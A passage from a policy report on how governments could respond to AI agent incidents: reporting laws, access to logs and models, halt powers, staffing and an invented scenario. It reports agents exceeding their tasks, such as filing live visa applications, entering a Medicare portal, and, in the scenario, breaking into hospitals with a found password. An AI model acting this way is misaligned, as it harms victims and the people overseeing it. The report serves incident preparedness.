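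The White House has asked for more than any of these laws require. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. No general federal law required such disclosure, and the practices that three agencies published the next day were voluntary.

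Congress passed a mandatory reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, with deadlines of 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. In July CISA expected to finish the rule implementing it by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Even when the rule takes effect, it will mostly bind the victims of attacks. A power company would have to report a break-in, but it might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

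### The agent's records

OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of old runs. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, the 19 June record would have been gone more than three weeks before 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the breach.

The federal practices call for developers to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, preserve other evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause. The state laws require developers to report incidents but, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of serious cases. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, since a victim may see only an unfamiliar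 connection to its server.

Officials should be able to read the log itself, because a company's summary can mislead, as Lehman's liquidity reports did in 2008. An AI company might well have another AI system summarise a run too long for anyone to read, and officials would then be relying on a second system's account of the first. But raw logs can contain customers' private data, so a law that lets officials demand them would have to say who may read them and for how long.

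More than 400 people attended NIST's May workshop on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

### The model itself

Logs show what an agent did on one occasion, so officials need to run the model to find out whether it would do the same again. The UK AI Security Institute needed to replay a scenario to learn that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person made no difference to its behavior. CISA, by contrast, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

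President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 partly addresses this. It told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back, fearing it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The final order disclaims any intention to create a licensing or permit system (Davis Wright Tremaine 2026).

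Thirty days is much longer than the Fed had at Bear Stearns, but a company may decline to take part. The arrangement also centres on a model's release to others, whereas the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. An incident like that can happen before a developer has any reason to offer the model for review. Officials would then need the exact version involved, with the tools and permissions it had at the time, because a public version with safeguards might behave quite differently.

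The EU has a firmer right of access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which let it demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. The AI Office, which does this work, may use this power when documents don't give it enough information or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU.

### Where copies run and whom to call

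When Lehman failed, nobody in government could say who would lose money. If an AI model proved faulty, the government would similarly need to know who was running it. A developer can identify copies on its own computers, and a cloud provider can often tell which of its customers are running the model. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that governments make cloud providers check who is buying large amounts of computing power, as banks check their customers. This would help with a stolen model that needs a data centre, but not with a small one that runs on a laptop.

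Matias and Zhang (2026) are worried about incidents involving small AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* describes University of Toronto research, published in June, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it moves between devices. No developer could switch off such a worm, and a law that requires only frontier developers to report incidents would probably miss it. Officials would depend on reports from victims, as epidemiologists do. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, which partly meets this need.

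Contacts cost almost nothing, but governments still lack them. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat in a public tips inbox until the next afternoon. The federal practices call for developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them, but a government also needs a number that developers can ring at night and someone awake to answer it. None of the three reporting laws obliges a developer to tell the victim, though the federal practices advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and list this step before notifying the government.

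### The powers officials could use

In past crises, officials often relied on laws written for other purposes, and they would probably do the same in an AI incident in 2026.

| Power | The earlier case | What might serve in December 2026 | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | Bank examiners could inspect Y2K repairs, while GAO could only survey drug firms | FTC subpoenas; EU requests for information | Slow in America; fast enough in Europe only if the company cooperates |
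| Pause or shut down a system | Nobody could take over Lehman outside bankruptcy | Export controls; EU orders to restrict or recall a model | Built for foreign access or for products on the European market |
| Require fixes at infrastructure operators | Bank regulators could enforce Y2K repairs | CISA directives; orders from some industry regulators | Uneven outside federal agencies |
| Spend money | The Treasury used a currency fund to stop a run | A federal fund for responding to cyber incidents | Small, and meant for cyberattacks |
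| Tell other countries | Lehman had subsidiaries in London and elsewhere | Informal contacts between agencies | No binding duty |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and can demand documents and testimony from almost any company. CBS News reported that the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC had opened that investigation in the summer, and it must go to court if a company refuses to comply. Its subpoenas can help establish afterwards whether a company misled the public, much as the bankruptcy examiner did at Lehman, but they would be little help on the night of an incident.

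The Defense Production Act might also provide the authority to get information from AI developers. Congress passed it in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War, and it lets the president collect information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on large training runs and the results of their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The order is a recent precedent for using the law this way, though a disputed one, and its revocation shows that standing authority is weak when it depends on one president's view of an old statute.

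*A halt.* The Commerce Department used export controls on Mythos and Fable. These controls can take effect quickly, and Congress has exempted decisions under the export control law from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. But they are designed to keep technology from foreigners. If a model were damaging hospitals in Ohio, restricting foreign access would be poorly suited to the problem unless the developer found it easiest to switch the model off for everyone.

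Under the AI Act, the EU can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. The relevant articles provide for a dialogue with the company and set no emergency timetable. An older American law, the Communications Act, goes further and allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Using that power to stop one AI agent would be reckless, since the same cables carry everyone else's telephone calls and hospital records.

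Criminal law is easier to apply to people than to AI agents. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, according to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). That fits a fraudster who directs an agent. In a control incident, by definition, nobody directed the agent to do what it did, and the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

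*Fixes.* CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, as it did with the PHP flaws, and the June order tells it to issue more. The June order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to work with private companies to set up a clearinghouse that will coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). Private operators mostly answer to the regulators of their own industries, whose powers vary. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report incidents and tighten their defences. Regulators of the electricity grid, banks and nuclear plants can also impose such rules, but some industries have no regulator that can. One proposal would treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure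 sector* (Johnson (2026)) describes this as a way to open up federal services and resources to the industry. Designation would give CISA a closer relationship with developers but would not by itself let CISA give them orders.

In 2021 Congress provided $100 million over five years for a fund that helps victims of significant cyber incidents. The Treasury's currency fund had about 500 times as much in 2008, though stopping an AI agent should cost far less than stopping a run on money market funds. The cyber fund's scope is a larger problem than its size, because it might not cover an incident in which an agent misused payments or industrial machinery without hacking anything.

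Under the International Health Regulations, a government that judges an outbreak might be an international emergency has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization. No equivalent treaty covers AI. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. If OpenAI had told California about the Medicare breach, someone in the US federal government would still have had to tell the Australian government.

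### A standing power to halt a system

The most contested question about legal powers is whether governments should have a general power to switch off a dangerous AI system, and earlier crises provide evidence on both sides.

Lehman Brothers is the best argument for having these legal powers before an incident, since Congress created a power to wind down such a firm only after the crisis. An AI company in trouble might keep a faulty model running because its customers would leave if it stopped. Waiting for Congress would take at least the fifteen days it took to pass the bank rescue in 2008, and a harm that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold in that time.

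Emergency powers can also do harm. During COVID, the FDA used one in a way that kept working tests out of use, though nobody there intended the delay. Developers could make a similar complaint about a halt order. Businesses, hospitals and security teams use the same models, so halting one can hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. In October 2026 researchers had just used AI to find the PHP flaws, and a halt that week might have hindered the people repairing websites more than the attackers.

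No company is known to have refused to stop a misbehaving agent in 2026. In the Medicare case the run had ended before anyone noticed, and in the British test the operator was itself a government body, so the power to order a stop would have changed neither case. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from badly built test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented, rather than from models outwitting the people running them. If so, ordinary security rules would do more good than an emergency power. That seems right for the incidents so far, but those rules may not be enough in a future incident where the company believes its agent is harmless and officials do not.

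A rough calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a widely used model is worth $100 million a day to its users, so a three-day halt costs $300 million. Officials suspect that copies of it are attacking other companies, and believe that if they are right, a halt would prevent $5 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if the chance that they are right exceeds

$300 million ÷ $5,000 million = 6 percent.

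An official with the logs and someone able to read them could probably tell a 1 percent risk from a 50 percent risk within a day. A power to halt models could easily do more harm than good without that information, because the official would be guessing and would either halt models too often or wait too long.

The two lessons conflict less than they appear to, because official delay has different effects under the FDA's rule and under a halt power. Laboratories needed permission before they could use their tests, so each day the FDA did not act kept tests out of use. If a halt order expires after a few days, the system can restart if officials are slow to act. A requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model, which the June order rejects, would carry much more of the FDA rule's risk than a short, expiring power to stop a system already causing harm. Officials could still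 misuse the halt power.

Officials would not always need to order a full shutdown. A company can end one agent's run, cut a model's connection to the internet, suspend one customer, withdraw one version or switch off everything. Britain's list of responses to a failing bank ranged from relaxing the bank's requirements to taking it into public ownership, and a similar list for AI would let officials ask for the least damaging step first. The federal practices already advise developers to build ways to quickly block, contain or end an agent's activity, and to decide in advance how they will respond to particular events. A company that had never made these preparations would find it hard to obey an order to halt.

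### Safeguards and companies' objections

American law already has emergency powers whose limits a halt power could copy. Since 2015 the energy secretary has been able to order measures to protect the electricity grid once the president declares an emergency, and each order lapses after 15 days unless the president renews it. Federal mine inspectors can stop work at a surface mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger. Mining companies argued that this denied them due process, but the Supreme Court upheld the power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because a company could get a quick decision on its objections afterwards.

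An AI company could have the same right to go before a judge within days while the halt stayed in force. Officials would have to record their reasons when they gave the order, as the Fed had to do when it approved an emergency loan with a governor missing. The reasons should name the harm officials expect, because a judge can test a claim that an agent is breaking into hospitals much more easily than a claim that a model threatens security. Kristoffersen (2026) warns in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

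Companies' most persuasive objection is that the information they hand over could be used against them in court. A candid report may say what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. American companies had the same fear about sharing information on Y2K, so the 1998 disclosure law limited their liability for statements made in good faith.

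GovAI proposes a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect a company that reports early and honestly. Aviation has had one for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days with a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI would need similar exceptions, because otherwise a developer could run a reckless test and escape punishment by reporting it promptly.

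Confidentiality can also keep other developers from learning from an incident. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027. According to GovAI, the EU does not require developers to share what they learn from an incident with the rest of the industry. Officials can easily justify withholding trade secrets or details of an unrepaired flaw, but not a type of failure that other companies' agents probably share. They could publish that part without naming the developer.

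Developers also fear that an unreleased model could be stolen from a government agency that holds a copy, and the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The June order promises protection for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak the model (Pillsbury). Officials could reduce the risk further by testing the model on the developer's computers, though they would then depend on the developer to give them the right version.

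Some objections are about uncertainty. When Trump signed the order, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) told developers to expect disputes over which models it covers and how much they must share if they take part. The reporting laws add to the burden, because one serious incident could soon require separate reports to California, New York and Brussels, with different definitions and deadlines. This is a nuisance, but a small one compared with the company's other work after an incident that killed someone, which is roughly the threshold at which the state laws apply.

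In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its law to influence rules elsewhere in the country and abroad. But California's emergency office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress has not yet passed such a rule for AI.

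## The staff, plans and exercises an AI incident would require

The power to demand an AI company's records or halt its system is useful only if someone on duty can read the records and decide what to halt. Officials would need about six kinds of skill on the first day of an AI incident. As of December 2026, no single agency was known to have people on call with all of them.

### Six skills for the first day

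| Skill | The question it answers | Why outsiders are a poor substitute that day |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Would the model do this again? | The people who know it best work for the company that made it |
| Agent forensics | What did the agent do, and where else did it go? | Same problem, and the company may prefer a mild account |
| Cyber response | Is the intruder out of the victim's systems? | Security firms are good at this, but in a large incident every victim rings them at once |
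| Computing infrastructure | Where are other copies running, and who can stop them? | Each cloud company sees only its own customers |
| Law | Which steps are lawful tonight? | Outside lawyers would need time to learn an agency's powers and precedents |
| The field that is hit | What breaks if we switch this off? | Each hospital or power company knows its own systems, but somebody has to compare them |

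Agent forensics is the newest of the six. An ordinary investigator looks for an intruder's traces on the victim's machines. An agent forensics analyst also reads the agent's log, which contains its instructions, the text the model wrote while deciding what to do, and every program it ran. The analyst uses the log to tell a control incident from an attack that somebody directed, so that officials know whether to look for a criminal or for a fault in the model.

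These people can work in different buildings. A hospital engineer at the health department counts as in-house if the AI specialists know how to reach her. In a 2025 study of emergency hiring, the think tank LawAI listed eight kinds of AI security talent, from safety research to data forensics. All eight are technical, so a government that recruited only from that list could still lack the lawyer and the hospital engineer.

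A first-day team need not be large. Suppose nobody is on call more than one week in four. Each skill then needs four people, and six skills need 24. If each costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the team costs

24 × $300,000 = $7.2 million a year.

Between incidents, the team's members could test models and run exercises. Four people per skill would be stretched if an incident lasted for weeks or two happened at once, and $300,000 is far less than a leading AI company would offer the best of them. Even at twice the cost, the team would be cheap by the standards of emergency agencies.

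### Who was on the payroll

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their makers intend). But UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

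CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

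The move has some merit because people who work near the president's advisers are harder to ignore than CAISSI was over Mythos. But their findings are also easier to suppress there, and a centre as small as CAISSI can't easily spare three senior people. Congress has not written CAISSI's duties into law, so the next administration could move them again.

CISA has lost far more people. Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that around 1,000 left during Trump's second term. Horizon puts the loss at a third of the agency, which would leave roughly 2,000 people. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, says the administration also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. In September the agency was trying to hire hundreds of people while its budget plan called for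 further cuts.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand the threat (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Republicans in Congress have also worried about the cuts to CISA, though they approved some of them. CISA could still do its basic job in October, when it told everyone to install the PHP fixes on the day they came out. Sending people to dozens of hospitals at once would be much harder.

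The NSA keeps its staff numbers secret, but it has people with security clearances and long experience of tracking intruders. Its AI Security Center works with CAISSI on testing models. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. A civilian agency also makes sense for incidents, because a hospital, for example, needs to know what happened, and an intelligence agency is slow to share what it knows.

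| Body | People | Money | Main weakness in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | About $15 million in 2026 | No permanent head, and nobody has to act on its findings |
| NSA AI Security Center | Secret | Secret | Hard for it to share what it finds |
| CISA | Roughly 2,000 | White House wants $700 million less | Depleted, with only acting directors under Trump |
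| UK AISI | More than three times CAISSI's | Just under $90 million, on Transformer's ratio | No power over companies |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned in 2024 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Its staff enforce and promote as well as test |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. It was to have 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). If the 120 days run from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, they end on 12 February 2027.

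Its first meeting produced no proposals for new laws or rules. The members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two of the officials who lead the force with Clayton have tasks that bear directly on incidents. Emil Michael, the defence official, is building the channel through which companies will report them. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office, which has to recruit the outside experts.

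CISA had no visible role in the White House AI task force when it was announced, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), published the next day. Four weeks later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the force, and experts warned that without it the force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The force says it will talk to those companies, as well as to consumers, religious organisations and AI firms (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). But CISA already deals with the infrastructure companies every day, and a hospital administrator who finds a strange login won't think to call the director of national intelligence.

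*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November the task force was discussing how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI. Such reporting falls under CISA, which was still waiting to issue its own reporting rule for the same industries. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, and renewing it would probably help a hospital administrator more than a new reporting channel would.

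Clayton could bring CISA in with one phone call, and a group with his access to the president might settle arguments between departments like those that dragged on for weeks over Mythos. But officials may mistake a committee with a report due in February for a team that could respond to an incident in December.

### Adding people quickly

LawAI concluded that the government could not bring in outside experts fast enough for a crisis. It found three promising ways to hire them:

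- Agencies can borrow people from universities, nonprofits and other governments and share the cost, but they can't borrow them from for-profit companies, which employ many of the best.
- They can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- They can use a flexible route called Schedule A, which has no way to share the cost of salaries.

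Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. If the Australian government had started a three-month hiring process on the day OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the new expert would have arrived five days before the breach became public.

Security clearances take even longer. LawAI estimates several months for a Secret clearance and six months to more than a year for the highest level. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts living in America. People who own shares in AI companies also face conflict-of-interest rules, and not many will sell their shares for a few weeks of government work.

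Officials could plan for people without security clearances to do much of the work after a break-in at a hospital, since neither the hospital's records nor the company's logs are state secrets. Trump's June order makes this harder for model testing by requiring a classified process for measuring how well models can hack (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

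LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve of AI experts whom the government has vetted beforehand. Members would train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. The administration has adopted the idea on paper. On 5 June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. That deadline passed on 3 October. The memorandum only requires the office to begin work, and it sets no size, budget or date for the reserve to be ready. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) compares the plan with an earlier AI talent reserve that stalled.

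The government has had more success with the US Tech Force, which places engineers in agencies for two years. It had brought in about 500 by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). About thirty companies support it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports, though its members still have the normal wait for clearances. These engineers are a real gain, but they will help in an incident only if agencies know which of them can read an AI agent's log. Agencies could find out by following LawAI's cheapest suggestion, which is for each of them to list the AI security skills it already has.

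The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISSI into a larger, permanent centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and a direct line to the president in an emergency. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, which is about 4.5 to 10 times CAISSI's 2026 budget. UK AISI's budget falls within that range for annual costs, so the running cost is not extravagant. Security is much of the reason for the setup cost. To examine a model's weights, the centre would have to hold a copy, which foreign governments would very much like to steal, so it would need a computing facility with no connection to outside networks.

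Congress is far from providing this. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISSI, but nobody has introduced it. Another bill would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, the most the House's spending ceiling allows. FAS expects its centre to take more than 18 months to reach full strength, and most of its staff would do research and testing.

A reserve could supply hundreds of people within days, but somebody already in government has to know whom to call and what to ask them. FAS's centre would have people who know this, but not for a year and a half. I would fund the small on-call team first, because it makes a reserve usable and the government could assemble much of it from people it already employs.

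### The case for relying on companies

The argument for leaving most of the work to AI companies and contractors is quite strong, and LawAI, which wants more government capacity, accepts much of it. Matching company salaries for hundreds of specialists would cost too much, and current pay limits probably forbid it. AI changes so fast that a person who left a leading company two years ago may no longer know how its agents work. The company can also act soonest.

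Governments already depend on companies even when there is no crisis. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it built with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). CAISSI probably could not have built many such tests alone on $15 million a year.

Relying on outside experts is a problem when they have an interest in the answer. Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. That conflict is manageable for a published benchmark, because outsiders can examine the questions, but it would be serious if a government were relying on Scale's experts after a Meta agent had broken into a bank. The company whose agent is responsible also has a reason to describe the event as small, and in a wide crisis every company will want to keep its best people.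 LawAI warns that companies may resist lending experts just when they are most useful.

Governments can divide the work by volume. Contractors can read thousands of logs, provided that somebody on the public payroll can check them. Suppose a contractor clears 1,000 logs as harmless, and a government analyst rereads 50 of them at random and agrees every time. If the contractor had been wrong about 6 percent or more, the chance of 50 agreements would have been at most

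0.94^50 ≈ 0.05.

So one analyst can get a fair idea of a contractor's reliability in a day or two without repeating the work.

Governments also need contracts for outside help in place before an incident. LawAI recommends "zero-hour" agreements, which keep experts on retainer for immediate use, and umbrella contracts, which let agencies order work quickly from several approved suppliers. The British Treasury had a similar arrangement for lawyers in 2007, but not for bankers.

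### What an exercise should test

In the United States, CISA held two AI exercises in 2024, the second with about 150 participants, and used them to write a voluntary playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, published in January 2025. Both exercises dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems, so they did little to prepare anyone for an AI agent that launches attacks on its own.

The June memorandum has the same gap. It defines AI incident response as dealing with an AI system's poor performance, lost data or leaks. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems while doing its task well has not obviously performed poorly. An exercise would quickly expose this kind of problem, for example if two departments each read the definition and concluded that the other was in charge.

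An exercise is useful only if someone acts on its findings. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Participants were unclear about which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble getting supplies. There was much the same confusion when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. Nobody acted on the British Treasury's 2004 exercise either, in the three years before the 2007 banking crisis. The Y2K centre's rehearsal in December 1999 went better, partly because everyone had to be ready by New Year's Eve. Organisers of an AI exercise would have to set their own deadlines, by assigning each fault to someone to fix by a given date and repeating the exercise after that date.

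The most useful exercise would probably start without warning on a weekend and test routine tasks. The organisers would time how long it took to reach a named person at the company, the agency, the victim and a foreign government. They would give the analysts a real log, many hours long, with the important step buried in the middle. They would also remove somebody, such as the only lawyer who knows the export rules, and see whether anyone else could do the job. A discussion around a table does not test these things, because people tend to say "we would contact the company" and move on.

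Officials could also make rehearsals more realistic by using a live agent. They would need to keep the agent off the internet, since UK AISI's test in July shows how an exercise can turn into an incident.

### Seventy-two hours

The following case is invented. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington (6 a.m. in London), an engineer at a Californian AI developer notices that an internal agent assigned to compare hospital waiting times has logged in to the computer systems of a hospital group in Ohio. She ends the run and finds that the agent had also entered the systems of a hospital trust in northern England.

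| Hours | Person | Information | Power | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Duty officer at CISA | The company's account, and which systems the agent entered | None needed to take a call | Night numbers for hospitals and for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 2–8 | Agent forensics analyst | The agent's full log | The company's consent | An agreed way to hand over logs |
| 4–12 | Hospital systems specialist | What depends on the machines the agent reached | Each hospital's control of its own network | A list of what hospitals can run on paper |
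| 12–30 | Model evaluator at CAISSI or UK AISI | The exact version, with the tools it had | Voluntary agreements with developers | A sealed copy of a typical hospital network |
| 24–36 | Senior official, with a lawyer and a computing specialist | Where other copies run, and who relies on them | Consent first, then export controls | A list of steps, mildest first |
| 36–72 | Investigators, with outside security firms | The developer's old logs and other hospitals' records | Requests, and contracts already signed | A rule for ending the emergency |

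The duty officer writes down the details of the engineer's call, then rings both hospitals and her British counterpart. She needs the right phone numbers to do this, but no special power. Without the numbers, the warning could sit in an inbox, as one did in Australia, and the English hospital might hear of the break-in from a journalist. The delay starts even earlier if the engineer doesn't know whom to ring, because no general federal law requires her company to call anyone that night.

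By breakfast time in Washington, an analyst reading the agent's log has found the important step. The agent came across a maintenance password in public code and tried it on two hospitals that use scheduling software from the same supplier. Every other customer of that supplier may be at risk. A subpoena would produce the log far too late to help, and without it officials would see two logins with a valid password in two countries and might not connect them. If they had the log but no analyst, they would get the company's summary, which might truthfully state that the agent viewed no medical records but leave out the password.

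The hospital specialist asks which other systems depend on the scheduling system. In Ohio it handles only outpatient appointments, so the hospital can disconnect it and use paper until Monday. In England it also sends the operating theatres their lists, so staff disconnect it and check Saturday's operations by hand against patients' notes. Without the specialist, cautious officials might advise both hospitals to disconnect everything. Doctors would lose access to test results, ambulances would have to go elsewhere, and the advice could hurt more people than the agent did. The British government can give firmer instructions to a public hospital than Washington can to a private one, but in both countries the hospital's own staff have to disconnect the system.

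By Saturday afternoon the evaluators want to know whether the agent would do it again. If it breaks in once in every 20 attempts, they need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. They can do the runs in parallel, but building a realistic hospital network for the agent to enter is slow, so they need one ready beforehand. Suppose the agent breaks in on 6 of 60 runs, and on none when it can't use passwords that it finds. The evaluators still don't know why it breaks in, and UK AISI needed 87 days to explain its own incident, but they can recommend blocking the agent from using passwords it finds. If the company declines to share the internal version, they can test only the public one, which might never break in at all.

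On Sunday morning the company tells officials that 400 customers use agents built on the same model, including hospitals that rely on them to write up patients' notes. The official in charge therefore asks for the mildest step that would work, stopping every copy from using passwords that its customer did not supply. The company agrees within an hour. If it refused, American officials could try export controls, which might protect the English hospital but not the one in Ohio. The lawyer needs to know this before the call, because an official who threatens to use a power that doesn't exist will have less influence afterwards.

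The computing specialist also has to ask about copies of the system that the company can't change. The June memorandum told national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or secretly modify AI systems that troops depend on. That demand is sensible in a war, but in an AI incident it means that someone on the team has to know about those copies and call the Pentagon, or the fault will remain in them.

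*The search.* On Sunday night the developer searches its old logs for the same password, and on Monday outside security firms begin checking the supplier's other customers. The firms can start that quickly only because a contract is already in place. Reserve members could help if they had clearances and their employers were willing to release them. At hour 60 the search finds a third hospital, which an agent had entered unnoticed nine days earlier, and the hospital specialist starts again with a new list of machines.

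By Tuesday the first two hospitals want to reconnect. Somebody has to tell them when it is safe, and that person needs to know that the supplier has changed the password, the agent left nothing behind, and the developer's change works. If the plan doesn't assign this job, each hospital will have to guess, and the more cautious one may still be cancelling appointments a week later.
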